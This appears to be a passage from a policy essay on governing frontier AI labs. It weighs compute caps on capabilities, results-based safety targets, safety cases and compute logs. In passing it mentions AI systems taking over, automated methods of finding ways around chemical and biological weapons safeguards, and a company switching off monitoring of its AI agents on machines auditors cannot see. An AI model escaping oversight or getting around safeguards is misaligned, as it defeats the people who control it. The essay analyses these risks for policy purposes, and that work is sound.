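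Capping capabilities compute addresses the source of the danger more directly. Larkfield uses 68 units on capabilities, including its dual-purpose work, so the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen discuss would force it to move 53. Even an audit error large enough to obscure its safety share couldn't hide a change that big. Gan's model also favours cutting capabilities research when safety learning depends little on chips, because extra safety compute then adds little knowledge, while a slower frontier gives all other learning more time. In the model, if nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, it is better to take extra safety chips from capabilities research, however many of those chips could later serve customers.

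Capping only training runs wouldn't be enough. Lifland argues that researchers would keep finding better methods while the runs waited for approval, and that this unused progress could produce a sudden burst once the runs went ahead. The cap therefore has to cover experiments too, which brings back the problem of telling one kind of experiment from another. A cap also doesn't produce safety research by itself. Dean and Larsen expect such a cap to cause a year's delay, which they think would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

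The most direct alternative is to require results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example. In February 2026 the company promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported in October that an automated system had met the goal. The number of chips the team used didn't count towards the goal, and relabelling a budget wouldn't have helped to meet it.

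But Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the result. The comparison it describes used bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards, so a verifier would want to know whether it tested its chemical-weapons safeguards the same way. The company also said it was only moderately confident of succeeding, because this was a research problem. Companies that face penalties for missed results will tend to promise results they already expect, as Chanel did.

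Targets for results can be gamed as easily as targets for inputs. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. An AI company could meet many benchmark targets by safetywashing, without doing any safety research. According to a post on the Responsible Scaling Policy, some of the policy's old requirements had also been distorting Anthropic's safety work, which is another example of the multitask problem.

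In a safety case, a company makes a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a particular system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for AI systems that might help with hacking. Reviewers can challenge each step of the argument, which is harder to do with a single percentage. However, the reviewers must be skilled and have the power to reject a case. Safety cases also cover today's system rather than the research needed for later ones, so a company could pass every one for two years while spending nothing on the problems that superintelligent systems would bring.

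That gap is the best reason to also keep a modest minimum share for research that no current product needs. Required results are the better test of whether a company may release a particular model.

Enforcing a rule about results also requires a compute log, with a complete list of the company's chips and a record of what they ran. Lifland points out that a company could follow a required safeguard, such as monitoring its AI agents, on the machines an auditor can see and switch it off on the ones an auditor can't.
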